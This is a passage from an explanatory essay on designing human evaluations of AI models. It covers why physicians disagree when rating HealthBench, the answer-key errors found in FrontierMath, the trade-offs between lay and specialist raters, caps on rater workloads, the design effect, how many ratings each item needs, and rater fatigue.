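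The physicians may also have worked quickly. After choosing between the answers, they reviewed AI-drafted rubrics, with at least two physicians checking each one. Lyu and colleagues report 632.2 hours of physician time at $24 an hour, or an average of 5.4 minutes per pair. If this total covers both the choices and the reviews, each pair had at least five readings, which averaged about a minute each. A physician with about a minute to compare two long answers may have to rely on first impressions, much as a layperson would.

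### Why physicians disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines disagreement within an all-specialist panel. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of AI models in health conversations. To check its automated grading, physicians decided whether a model's response met a particular criterion, such as seeking missing information or referring an emergency. In the data, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases, each a combination of a conversation, a response and a criterion. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

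Borgohain and Mariathas code each label as 1 (met) or 0 (not met) and divide the variance among three parts:

label = overall average + physician's leniency + effect of the criterion + remainder

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physicians differed little in leniency. The variance between them was 0.0043, so a physician one standard deviation more lenient than average would pass about seven more responses in every hundred. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven outlying physicians, but removing their votes reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. An evaluator with a similar panel would gain little by replacing its harshest members.

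The 81.8% remainder includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences in response quality, because the statistical model has no term for the quality of each response. A rough calculation can separate the two. When two people give yes-or-no labels to the same case, the average variance within the pair is half their disagreement rate, or about 0.11 here. Subtracting the variance from differences in the physicians' leniency leaves about 0.106, or 59% of the total variance, as disagreement. The other 23 points of the remainder come from differences between cases that both physicians recognised.

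The criterion was also a poor predictor of where physicians would disagree. It explained 15.8% of the variance in the labels but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the method.

#### Does it help to match the specialty?

Borgohain and Mariathas detected no effect of judging a case within one's own specialty (p = 0.40). They call the test underpowered, because the data do not record the physicians' specialties. They had a language model assign a specialty to each case, then assumed that each physician's specialty was the one he or she judged most often. On average, that specialty accounted for only 42% of a physician's cases, so many of these guesses may be wrong.

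The test also measured disagreement rather than accuracy. If a cardiologist notices a dangerous error that a dermatologist misses, their disagreement comes from the cardiologist's expertise. The result is therefore weak evidence against matching physicians to their specialties, and it is no evidence about replacing them with laypeople, since every rater was a physician.

#### Borderline answers and missing information

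Most disagreement occurred on borderline answers. The physicians disagreed on 38.5% of cases where their pass rate was below 50%, compared with 1.9% where it was above 94%. Part of this difference is unavoidable because the pass rate and the disagreement come from the same labels, and two people who both pass a case cannot disagree on it. Borgohain and Mariathas still found an effect when they left out each case's own labels, but it explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

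Physicians also disagreed more when information was missing. For part of the data, physicians had separately recorded whether a conversation involved uncertainty and whether more information could resolve it. Other physicians disagreed on 28.0% of the cases with resolvable uncertainty, such as a missing detail or an ambiguous phrase. They disagreed on 13.4% of the cases where medicine had no clear answer, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases without uncertainty. Physicians can agree that an honest answer to an open medical question should admit the doubt, but they find it harder to agree on how to respond to a user who asks whether a painkiller is safe with "my other tablets" without naming them.

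The evaluator in the health example should therefore look for such gaps before paying for more specialists. If the test is meant to show whether a chatbot asks for missing details, the gaps should stay, but the rubric should state which details a good answer would ask for. Fixing the gaps will not remove most of the disagreement, since this kind of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

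Some of the rest may be day-to-day variation, which Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure because nobody judged the same case twice. Also, 94.1% of the cases had only two judgments, so most disagreements were ties, which don't show what a larger group would decide.

### When specialist checking fails

Even careful review by specialists can miss errors. More than 60 mathematicians helped create FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and expert reviewers checked every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Second reviews of a random sample still found errors in about one problem in 20 (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024).

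The true rate was much higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* (2026) announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. Epoch released a new version on June 12, after that check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that 42% of the problems had contained errors. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The error rate was only slightly lower in the hardest tier than in the others, with 19 of its 50 problems corrected or removed.

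The collection had changed since 2024, so the 5% and the 42% do not describe exactly the same problems, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Epoch does not say why the reviewers missed so much. One possible reason is that many of the problems take a mathematician hours or days to solve. Reading the author's solution is much quicker, but a reviewer who does so can make the same mistake as the author. To catch it, the reviewer may have to solve the problem without seeing the solution.

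An evaluator should therefore ask how specialists checked an answer key, as well as who those specialists were. A second review gives little reassurance if it repeats the first reviewer's method. The AI-assisted review was useful partly because it used a different method, though Epoch still needed people to decide which flagged errors were real.

### Mixed panels

An evaluator can use both kinds of rater in one study. In the health example, generalists could judge whether an answer is clear and follows the user's instructions, while specialists judge whether it is medically correct. Specialists are not necessarily better at judging clarity, because they may not notice a term that would confuse a patient. The evaluator should report the two scores separately, so that clear writing can't make up for dangerous advice.

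It is not always obvious which questions need a specialist. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared lay and expert ratings of emotional support from AI models on three qualities, which it calls Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. The table shows agreement on a kappa scale:

| Comparison | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One expert with another | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Average of lay raters with average of experts | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

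On the first two qualities, the experts agreed much more with each other than the lay raters did with them. On Endorse, the figures are almost equal, but this does not show that lay raters are as good as experts. The experts hardly agreed with each other on this quality, and averaging tends to raise agreement by removing some individual variation. The evaluator may need to define the question more clearly before hiring either kind of rater.

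#### Sending split items to a specialist

For correctness, the evaluator can also start with generalists and send the items on which they disagree to a specialist. Suppose that two generalists, each right 70% of the time, judge all 1,200 health answers and err independently. They will both be right on 49% of the answers, both be wrong on 9% and disagree on 42%. If a specialist who is right 85% of the time decides the disputed answers, overall accuracy is

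0.49 + 0.42 × 0.85 = 0.85

This matches the accuracy of a specialist who judges everything, but the specialist rates only 504 answers instead of 1,200. The generalists' 2,400 ratings cost $12,000 at $5 each. If a specialist takes ten minutes per rating, the mixed panel is cheaper only if specialists earn more than about $103 an hour. Below that wage, the evaluator should have specialists judge everything.

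Shared mistakes undermine this arrangement as well. If 20% of the answers are misleading in the way described earlier, the two generalists will agree on the wrong verdict for 216 answers instead of 108. None of those 216 will reach the specialist, and overall accuracy will fall to 78%, even though the generalists will disagree on only 24% of the answers, which looks like an improvement.

To find such errors, the specialist should also check a random sample of the answers on which the generalists agreed. In a sample of 100, about 16 verdicts would be wrong if the generalists erred independently, and about 24 if they shared mistakes as above. A second specialist should confirm any rejection before the evaluator changes the score, because the first specialist can also be wrong. In the independent case, a specialist who is right 85% of the time would reject about 26 of the 100 verdicts, and about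 half of those rejections would be mistaken.

The HealthBench analysis suggests that evaluators may not be able to save money by identifying difficult items in advance. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from features such as response length and the wording of the criterion. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, their best model using such features would pick the disputed one 58% of the time, barely better than guessing. Generalists can mark items as outside their knowledge, but evaluators may have to collect the first judgments to learn which other items need a specialist.

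#### Levels of expertise

Specialists also differ in experience, and an evaluator can use the most senior ones sparingly. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese medical test of 2,500 cases built by 141 physicians. A second physician reviewed each case, and senior clinicians later audited a random sample of about 20%, revising or removing the cases that failed. To set a benchmark for the scores, Zheng and colleagues used 135 physicians, 80 of them residents (doctors still in specialist training), with a chief physician responsible for quality control.

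These physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and an independent group of physicians graded them against the test's rubrics. The answers met only 34% of the criteria, even though other physicians had written or reviewed those criteria. The models in the study met between 40% and 52%, but an AI model graded their answers, so the figures are not directly comparable. A busy doctor may give a short, safe answer that omits many desirable details, while a chatbot can list them all. A rubric written by specialists can therefore reward more thoroughness than specialists consider necessary in practice.

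### When the lay view is what matters

Sometimes the evaluator wants to know what ordinary users think or understand, and specialists can only guess at that. If the question is which chatbot patients prefer, there is no right answer apart from the patients' own choices. A patient who prefers a warmer reply and another who prefers a shorter one may both be right about what they prefer, so the evaluator should publish the split in opinion instead of taking a majority vote and treating the minority as mistaken.

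The panel must then resemble the intended users, and the number of people matters more than the number of ratings. If 60% of a random sample of 20 patients prefer the first chatbot, the 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points. With 400 patients, it is about 5 points. Asking the same 20 patients to judge more answers would measure their preferences more precisely but add little information about other patients. A large sample of young, confident internet users would also be a poor guide to what elderly patients want.

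Understanding, unlike preference, can be right or wrong. A patient may call an answer clear and still take the wrong dose. The evaluator can have patients read the answer and say what they would do next, then have a clinician judge whether that action is safe.

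## Dividing the items among raters

After choosing a panel, the evaluator has to decide which rater judges which items. The easiest method is to let raters take items from a shared queue until none are left, but fast or eager raters then judge far more items than the others. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) notes that many evaluation platforms, including Amazon Mechanical Turk, set no limit on a rater's load by default.

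### Why uneven loads distort an average

Suppose three of the 20 health raters each do 20% of the 2,400 ratings, and the other 17 share the remaining 40%. The three do 480 ratings each and the others about 56. If one of the three is half a point harsher than the typical rater, that rater lowers the average score by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 points. With an equal load of 120 ratings, the same rater would lower it by 0.025 points.

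The evaluator does not know in advance who is harsh, but can work out how much error to expect. If rater r gives a share wᵣ of all the ratings, and the raters' severities vary independently with variance σ²ₛ, severity adds this much error to the panel's average score:

error variance = σ²ₛ × Σ wᵣ²

When n raters have equal loads, Σ wᵣ² is 1/n. For an uneven panel, 1 / Σ wᵣ² is the effective number of raters, meaning the number of equally loaded raters who would produce the same severity error. In the health example, this is

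1 / (3 × 0.20² + 17 × (0.40/17)²) = 1 / 0.129 = 7.7

The evaluator has paid to recruit and train 20 people but gets no more protection against severity than about eight would give. Collecting more ratings would not help if each person's share stayed the same.

Capping each rater at 10% of the ratings, or 240, fixes most of the problem. If the three busiest raters stop at 240, the other 17 do about 99 each. The last column below assumes that severity has a standard deviation of half a point on a five-point scale.

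| Division of the 2,400 ratings | Effective number of raters | Standard error from severity |
|---|---:|---:|
| 120 each | 20 | 0.11 |
| Three raters do 480 each | 7.7 | 0.18 |
| Three raters do 240 each | 17 | 0.12 |

The cap moves 720 ratings to the other 17 raters, which gives each of them about seven more hours of work. It can also delay the study, since the fastest raters have to stop while slower ones finish.

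A 10% cap does not guarantee 17 effective raters. If ten people did 240 ratings each and the other ten did nothing, nobody would exceed the cap, but the effective number would be ten. In general, a cap of share c guarantees only 1/c effective raters. The evaluator should therefore calculate the effective number during the study, while there is still time to reassign items. (A cap on shares also does not prevent fatigue, which depends on hours of work.)

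### The design effect

Survey researchers use a related quantity, the design effect, to compare the error in a set of ratings with the error if every rating had come from a different person:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the mean load and ρ is the raters' share of the total variance. Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the number of independent ratings that would be equally precise.

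In HealthBench, the physicians' share of the variance was only 2.4%, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. But 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments, or about 327 each, so the design effect is

1 + (327 − 1) × 0.024 = 8.8

The 60,896 judgments therefore give about as precise an estimate of the overall pass rate as 6,900 judgments from 6,900 different physicians. The 95% margin of error rises from about 0.3 percentage points to 1 point, which would matter only if the evaluator needed a very precise pass rate.

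The design effect also shows when more work from the same people adds little. However many judgments the 186 physicians made, they could not provide more information than 186 / 0.024 = 7,750 independent judgments. They are already at 89% of that limit, so the evaluator would need more physicians to improve the estimate much further.

When loads are uneven, using the mean load underestimates the design effect. The correct value of m is the total number of ratings divided by the effective number of raters. For the uneven health panel, this is 2,400 / 7.7, or about 311, rather than the mean of 120. If the health raters' share of the variance were also 2.4%, the design effect would be 3.9 with equal loads, 8.4 with the uneven loads, and 4.4 with the cap. The HealthBench figure of 8.8 is also a minimum, because it assumes that every physician had the same load.

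Face-to-face surveys have a similar problem because interviewers can influence the answers they collect. *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes* analyses the sixth round of the European Social Survey and finds that, in many countries, interviewers affected the variance of the estimates more than the sampling design did. The European Social Survey's *Data Collection* (2023) sets a maximum of 48 sample units per interviewer, counted before refusals.

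Unlike a percentage cap, a fixed cap of 48 ratings per person forces the evaluator to hire more people as the study grows. In an evaluation with 24,000 ratings, a 10% cap would let one person do 2,400 of them. With ρ at 2.4%, a cap of 48 also keeps the design effect below 2.2. But it would require at least 50 raters for the health study, and recruiting and training another 30 people might cost more than the extra precision is worth.

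Both formulas apply to absolute scores, such as a chatbot's average rating, and assume that the evaluator assigns items at random. If one rater receives mostly difficult questions, perhaps because the evaluator matches items to expertise, that rater's low scores may reflect the questions rather than harsh grading. Neither formula includes the error from the choice of items.

### When severity cancels

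The health evaluator wants to know which chatbot is better. Rater severity affects that comparison much less if the same people rate both chatbots, because a harsh rater lowers both scores. The next table is again based on a standard deviation of half a point for severity and equal loads for all raters.

| Assignment | Standard error of the difference between chatbots, from severity |
|---|---:|
| Ten raters judge only the first chatbot and ten only the second | 0.22 |
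| Each rater receives answers from both at random | 0.02 |
| Each rater judges both answers to a prompt | 0 |

Random assignment removes most of the error because each rater sees roughly equal numbers of answers from the two chatbots. Uneven loads hardly change this. Someone who does 480 ratings will see about 240 answers from each chatbot, so even a very harsh rater will barely distort the comparison.

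Severity may not cancel completely in practice, because a rater harsh enough to give both answers the lowest score cannot record that one is better.

Raters' preferences also do not cancel out. If one chatbot writes longer answers, raters who like long answers will favour it on prompt after prompt, and their preference will count for more if they do more of the work. If raters' preferences between the two chatbots have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, they add a standard error of 0.09 with equal loads, 0.14 with three raters doing 20% each, and 0.10 with the cap. The cap is therefore still useful when every rater judges both chatbots, though here because it limits how much any one rater's preference counts.

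### Testing assignments on real translations

Riley and colleagues at Google tested several ways of dividing translations from a 2022 machine translation contest among raters. The translations came from 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese systems, counting one set of human translations for each language pair as a system. Professional translators marked each error they found and classified its type and severity, and a formula converted the marks into scores.

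| | English-German | English-Chinese |
|---|---:|---:|
| Documents | 181 | 181 |
| Segments, usually sentences | 1,315 | 2,037 |
| Raters in the pool | 7 | 6 |
| Raters per document | 3 | 3 |
| Groups of documents | 7 | 2 |

For each document, the same three people rated every system's output, producing nearly 140,000 segment ratings. Riley and colleagues could then simulate smaller studies by using a rule to choose one of the three raters for each document. They could repeat the choice many times and check whether the simulated studies ranked the systems the same way.

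Their main measure is stable ranking probability. They take two simulated studies that used the same method and list every statistically significant difference between systems in one of them. The pair counts as stable if the other study puts all those systems in the same order, whether or not its own differences are significant. The stable ranking probability is the share of ordered pairs that pass:

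SRP = stable ordered pairs of studies / all ordered pairs of studies

If one study finds that system A is significantly better than B and that C is significantly better than D, the other study must also rank A above B and C above D. A single reversal makes the pair of studies unstable. Riley and colleagues chose this strict rule because some systems were so far apart in quality that almost every study ranked them correctly, and those easy cases dominated ordinary measures of correlation.

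An insensitive method can score well on this measure because a study with few significant differences is easy to reproduce, and one with none counts as perfectly stable. A ranking can also be stable but wrong, as Riley and colleagues acknowledge.

#### Giving one rater all the outputs for an input

Having one person rate every system's translation of the same document gave the clearest improvement. In English-German, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with assigning translations without this rule. Raters still saw one translation at a time.

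Riley and colleagues also tried giving each rater equal numbers of translations from every system, but from different documents. This helped a lot, though usually less than having the same rater score every system's translation of a document. Both methods cancel out a rater's general severity, but the second also cancels out the document's difficulty and any reaction the rater has to its subject, such as a strict view of how legal texts should sound.

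The health evaluator should therefore assign prompts instead of individual answers. With two raters per prompt and equal loads, each rater would judge both answers to 60 prompts, and the 10% cap would be 120 prompts.

The evaluator should also vary which raters score the same prompts. The six English-Chinese raters worked in two groups of three who never rated the same documents. If one group gave lower scores, nobody could tell from the scores alone whether its members were harsher or its documents were worse. The seven English-German raters rotated through overlapping groups, so any two raters' scores can be compared directly or through other raters. Twenty health raters can form 190 different pairs, so 600 prompts allow about three prompts per pair.

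#### Adjusting scores afterwards

An evaluator can also try to remove differences between raters after the study. Riley and colleagues tested three adjustments, and the most successful was the Z-score:

adjusted score = (score − rater's average score) / standard deviation of the rater's scores

This adjustment gives harsh and lenient raters the same average and prevents raters who use the whole scale from counting for more than those who stay near the middle. The improvement was usually modest when one rater had all the outputs for a document and loads were equal. It was larger when loads were very uneven or when the evaluator had split a document's outputs among raters. Riley and colleagues recommend the adjustment only weakly, since it helps most in studies that ignore their other advice.

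The adjustment can distort the results when raters see different mixtures of items. If one person rates mostly the better chatbot and another mostly the worse one, giving both raters the same average will erase much of the real difference between the chatbots. Adjusted scores also lose their original meaning. A reader can tell from an adjusted score of 0.3 that an answer was somewhat better than that rater's average, but not whether it was safe. The evaluator should publish the unadjusted scores as well.

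#### Equal loads helped in one language pair and hurt in the other

Riley and colleagues measured the evenness of loads with normalised entropy:

H = −Σ wᵣ log wᵣ / log n

The entropy is 1 when all n raters do equal amounts and 0 when one rater does everything. It can make an uneven panel look better than it is. The health panel with three dominant raters has an entropy of 0.82 but only 7.7 effective raters out of 20. The most uneven studies that Riley and colleagues could simulate were more extreme, with two effective raters out of six for English-Chinese and about 2.6 out of seven for English-German.

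Rankings were more stable with equal loads in English-German, but with very uneven loads in English-Chinese. Riley and colleagues attribute this difference to how well pairs of raters agreed, which they measured with Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| | English-German | English-Chinese |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average agreement on the ranking for a single document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
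| Agreement on the ranking over all shared documents | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Documents shared by raters who overlapped | 25 to 52 | 90 or 91 |

The English-Chinese raters often disagreed about single documents but reached similar rankings overall. So, according to Riley and colleagues, one rater who judged a whole group of documents would produce about the same ranking as another. When several raters divided the group, each saw fewer documents, so the ranking depended more on which rater received which documents. Riley and colleagues consider the low agreement on single documents a sign of excessive noise. They recommend equal loads together with clear instructions and training, which should reduce the noise.

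The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers proposed it after seeing the results and did not test whether better training would have made equal loads work in English-Chinese. The two datasets also differ in their systems, raters, document lengths and groups. The higher overall agreement in English-Chinese may also come partly from the larger number of shared documents, because averaging over 90 documents removes more noise than averaging over 25.

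The explanation also requires that each rater's unusual judgments tend to cancel out over his or her own documents. If raters' disagreements about single documents are instead independent, they add the same error to the average whether one person or three people rate the group, so uneven loads do no better.

The simulation may also have favoured uneven loads. In the most extreme English-Chinese studies, one of three people rated all of the first group of documents and one of three other people rated all of the second. This allows only nine combinations, so about one pair of simulated studies in nine would use identical ratings and agree automatically. Studies with equal loads almost never use identical ratings. The effect is smaller in English-German, where more combinations were possible.

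One result does support part of their account. Adjusting the scores of equally loaded raters did not close the English-Chinese gap, so the raters' general harshness and use of the scale are unlikely to explain it.

Recommending equal loads is still sensible, mainly because an evaluator does not know beforehand whether raters share overall preferences. An uneven division may do no harm or even help if they do, but two or three busy raters can decide the ranking if they don't. The English-Chinese result is a good reason not to delay a study just to make loads exactly equal, but it doesn't justify removing the cap.

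### More items or more ratings per item

The evaluator must also choose between rating many items once and rating fewer items several times. Riley and colleagues compared studies with one rater per translation to studies with half as many documents and two raters for each. For the same total number of ratings, single ratings consistently gave more stable rankings. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend one rating per item, but they warn that the result may not hold for other tasks or for raters less experienced than their professional translators.

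There is a simple reason to expect this result when the evaluator compares average scores. Suppose that N prompts each have K raters, and each rater judges both chatbots' answers. Leaving aside raters' lasting preferences for one chatbot, the error variance of the average difference is

σ²ₚ / N + σ²ₑ / (NK)

where σ²ₚ is how much the true difference varies from prompt to prompt, and σ²ₑ is how much raters vary on the same prompt. The budget fixes NK, so a second rater for each prompt leaves the second term unchanged and doubles the first. The health study's 2,400 ratings are 1,200 judgments of a pair of answers. If both standard deviations are one point, the possible divisions are:

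| Prompts | Raters per prompt | Standard error of the difference |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,200 | 1 | 0.041 |
| 600 | 2 | 0.050 |
| 240 | 5 | 0.071 |
| 120 | 10 | 0.096 |

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar result for a different kind of test. An evaluator compares two classifiers, such as filters that label messages harmful or harmless, and picks the one that agrees more often with human labels. With a large enough budget, the evaluator is most likely to pick the better classifier by collecting one label per message. For smaller budgets, they checked more than four billion combinations of values numerically, and one label per message was always best.

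A simplified version of their argument shows why. If each label is right with probability q, labeling mistakes shrink the expected gap between the classifiers to 2q − 1 times its true size. For labels that are right 70% of the time, this factor is 0.40. The majority vote of three such labels is right 78% of the time, which makes the factor 0.57, or 1.42 times as large. But giving one label each to three times as many messages reduces random error by a factor of √3, or 1.73, which is a bigger gain.

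The proof assumes that each label is more likely to be right than wrong, so it does not cover misleading answers that fool most generalists. Dorner and Hardt also identify exceptions, including label errors that systematically favour the worse classifier and items that are expensive to obtain.

The cost of items can easily matter in AI evaluation, since a specialist may need hours to write a good test task. If an item costs cᵢ and each rater's judgment of it costs cᵣ, the formula for the error variance gives the best number of raters per item:

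K = √[(cᵢ / cᵣ) × (σ²ₑ / σ²ₚ)]

Judging both answers to a health prompt costs $10. If a physician charges $40 to write a prompt and the two variances are equal, two raters per prompt is best. If the physician charges $90, three is best. If the prompts are real questions that cost almost nothing to collect, one rater is enough.

### Why other researchers recommend more than ten

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) seem to give the opposite advice. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) report that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that evaluators often need more than ten to capture the range of human opinion.

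In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated ratings based on five sets of real ones. The sets covered toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations (DICES), offensive content judged by people in 21 countries (D3code), and two questions about tweets on jobs. The simulated people and two simulated models each gave K responses to N items. Model A's responses followed the same distribution as the people's, while model B's included some random noise. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of human ratings that could reliably show that A was better.

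The answer depended on how they compared the models with people. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common response matches the most common human response. Total variation measures the distance between the full distributions of model and human responses. If 60% of human responses and 90% of a model's responses label a comment toxic, the item counts as a match for accuracy, but the total variation is |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6.

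The table gives the smallest successful budget at one level of noise and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget.

| Data | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: ratings per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: ratings per item |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
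| Jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two ratings per item were best in four of the five sets, much as Riley and colleagues recommend. The advice to use more than ten is based mainly on measures such as total variation. A single rating cannot show that people are divided, because it makes a 60–40 split look like 100–0 or 0–100. Ten ratings estimate the 60% with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and 100 ratings reduce it to about 5.

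Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast for numerical ratings in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* When they measured the average distance between a model's scores and people's scores, extra ratings per item helped more than extra items, and even a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters for each. When they counted which model was closer on each item, extra items helped more than extra ratings. If one model is off by 0.10 on an item and the other by 0.12, a new set of ratings might change the 0.10 to 0.11, but the first model would still be closer.

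Which measure makes sense depends on the task. Evaluators usually treat disagreement between two professional translators over whether an error is major as noise, and want the average. But if people in different countries disagree about whether a comment is offensive, that disagreement may be what the evaluator wants to measure. The same topic can require either approach. A company choosing between two safety filters may need only the majority view, while a company checking whether a minority of users would find its chatbot offensive needs many ratings of each answer.

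#### How far to trust the larger numbers

Evaluators should not simply copy the numbers for total variation. A total of 1,000 ratings at 140 per item covers only seven items, and 250 ratings at 240 per item covers only one. So few items were enough in the simulation because model B's responses contained noise on every item. A real chatbot may answer questions about headaches well and questions about drug interactions badly, and a test with seven prompts could easily miss this.

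The best number of ratings per item also depends on what the evaluator tries to minimise. The figures above come from significance tests. When the researchers instead looked for the narrowest confidence interval for total variation at the same budgets, the best numbers were between one and eight. Their laboratory could not afford to collect new ratings to check these predictions.

Both sets of simulations treat each rating as if it came from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption by resampling real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. In the data on toxic comments, the same raters judged all 20 comments in a batch. Telling the models apart on accuracy took 500 ratings when the researchers ignored this and 2,500 when they kept the batches together. They tested only certain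 totals, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. The increase arises much as the design effect does, because several ratings from one person contain less information than the same number from different people.

This later study also casts doubt on the rule that one rating per item is enough for accuracy. At the same level of noise, the best number of ratings per item for accuracy was 40 in DICES, compared with one in *Forest vs Tree*, and 100 in D3code, compared with two. One rating was still best for toxic comments, but that dataset has only about five real ratings per comment. When the researchers cut DICES to five raters, its results looked more like those for toxic comments, and they suggest that the small number of raters may explain the toxic-comment result. An evaluator who wants the majority view on a divisive question should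 therefore run a pilot with many raters before settling on one rating per item.

#### Choosing a division for the health study

If the evaluator only wants to know which chatbot is better on average and can easily get more prompts, 1,000 prompts would be better than 600. One rater could compare the two answers to each prompt, and a second rater could repeat the comparison for 200 of the prompts. This takes 1,200 comparisons, the same as rating 600 prompts twice, and still lets the evaluator measure agreement between raters. If only 600 suitable prompts exist, it is reasonable to use the remaining comparisons for a second rating of each.

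If the evaluator also wants to know how many patients would find an answer alarming, 20 people are too few, however the work is divided. As with patients' preferences, a precise estimate requires more people rather than more ratings from each.

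## How much one person can rate

The 10% cap limits each health rater to 240 ratings, however long they take. To work out how many people the study needs, the evaluator also has to count hours:

raters needed = (ratings × hours per rating) / (hours per rater per day × working days)

Patwardhan and colleagues describe 1,980 comparisons per model, which at over an hour each would take about 2,000 expert-hours if graders made each one separately. This total is an estimate from those figures, not one that OpenAI reported. The real figure may be lower, because a grader who ranked several deliverables for the same task had to read the request and reference files only once.

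An expert who graded for six hours a day would do 90 hours in 15 working days, so 22 experts could supply the hours for one model. But 44 occupations with three graders per output require at least 132 people if nobody covers two occupations, and each person would have only about 15 hours of work per model. The number of occupations therefore determines the size of the panel, and fatigue hardly matters. Fatigue would matter if the same 132 people had to grade all seven models in the study within the 15 days, since each would then have about 105 hours of work.

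### Tiredness and accuracy

The formula needs a figure for hours per day. Research on exam scorers, radiologists and nurses offers some guidance, though none of them were rating AI outputs.

Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, compared four work schedules for 72 people who scored the speaking section of TOEFL, an English test. The schedules differed in the length of the shift and of the sessions between breaks. Of about 14,000 recorded answers, 5,446 already had a trusted score, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as consistency. Accuracy was high overall, but raters with shorter shifts or sessions did better on average. The best of the four schedules was a six-hour shift divided into three two-hour sessions.

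The time of day made little difference in a much larger study of American school tests. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, analysed 644,670 scores from 1,329 raters on a scale from 0 to 2. On average, a rater's score was about 0.15 points away from the experts' score. Evening raters' scores were 0.012 points further away than day raters', or roughly one extra one-point error in every 83 answers, even though the evening shift was shorter (3.75 hours, compared with 6.5). Raters chose their own shifts, so the evening group may have differed in other ways, such as having already worked another job that day. Palermo found no overall change in accuracy over successive days of scoring, although individual raters had better and worse days.

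Studies of radiologists find larger effects, but not consistently. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, review several laboratory experiments:

| Task | Readers | Accuracy when rested | Accuracy when tired |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fractures, before and after a day's work | 20 radiologists and 20 residents | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| Lung nodules, before and after a day's work | 22 residents | 79% | 75% |
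| Major fractures, with and without eight hours' work beforehand | Two groups of 20 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| Bone X-rays, in the daytime and after an overnight shift | 12 radiologists and residents | 0.926 | 0.806 |

In the lung nodule experiment, 22 fully qualified radiologists showed no such decline. The overnight shift harmed performance the most, but it combined long hours with lost sleep, which an evaluator can easily avoid.

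Very long shifts also look harmful in hospitals. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton cite a study of ten residents on shifts of more than ten hours. Of the reports they wrote in the last two hours, 2% needed major correction, compared with 1% of their earlier reports. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites evidence that radiologists' errors peak 10 to 12 hours into a shift. It also cites a comparison in which the rate of major discrepancies on common types of scan was only slightly higher overnight (0.14%) than in the daytime (0.13%).

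#### A million mammograms

The largest study of shorter sessions found no clear decline. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) followed 360 experts as they read the mammograms of 1.07 million women in England. The experts set their own pace and took breaks when they liked. As they read 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which usually took over two hours, the rate at which they found cancer did not change significantly. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because of fewer false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that breast screening programmes should let experts choose the length of their sessions instead of limiting continuous viewing.

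The result does not rule out a modest decline in detection. The odds of detection changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional cases (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). If that ratio held throughout a session, the odds after 200 cases would be 0.998⁴⁰ times the starting odds, or about 8% lower, with an interval from 21% lower to 3% higher.

The experts may also have become more reluctant to call women back, rather than better at recognising cancer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues favour this explanation, citing Norwegian data in which false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases while cancers found fell by 5%. A rater looking for harmful chatbot answers could likewise become faster and raise fewer false alarms while missing more of the subtle cases.

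University markers, by contrast, seem to become harsher as they go. Pei, Wang and Li (2023) examined over 30 million grading records and found that work graded later received lower scores, harsher comments and more complaints. The difference in scores was 3 to 4 points out of 100, according to Georgetown University's *Unintended consequences of order of grading*. The complaints are weak evidence of careless grading, since students with lower scores have more reason to complain. But a difference that size could decide a close comparison between chatbots if raters finish one chatbot's answers before starting the other's. The evaluator should randomise the order of the answers for each rater, which protects the comparison whether raters become harsher or more lenient.

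#### Decisions and breaks

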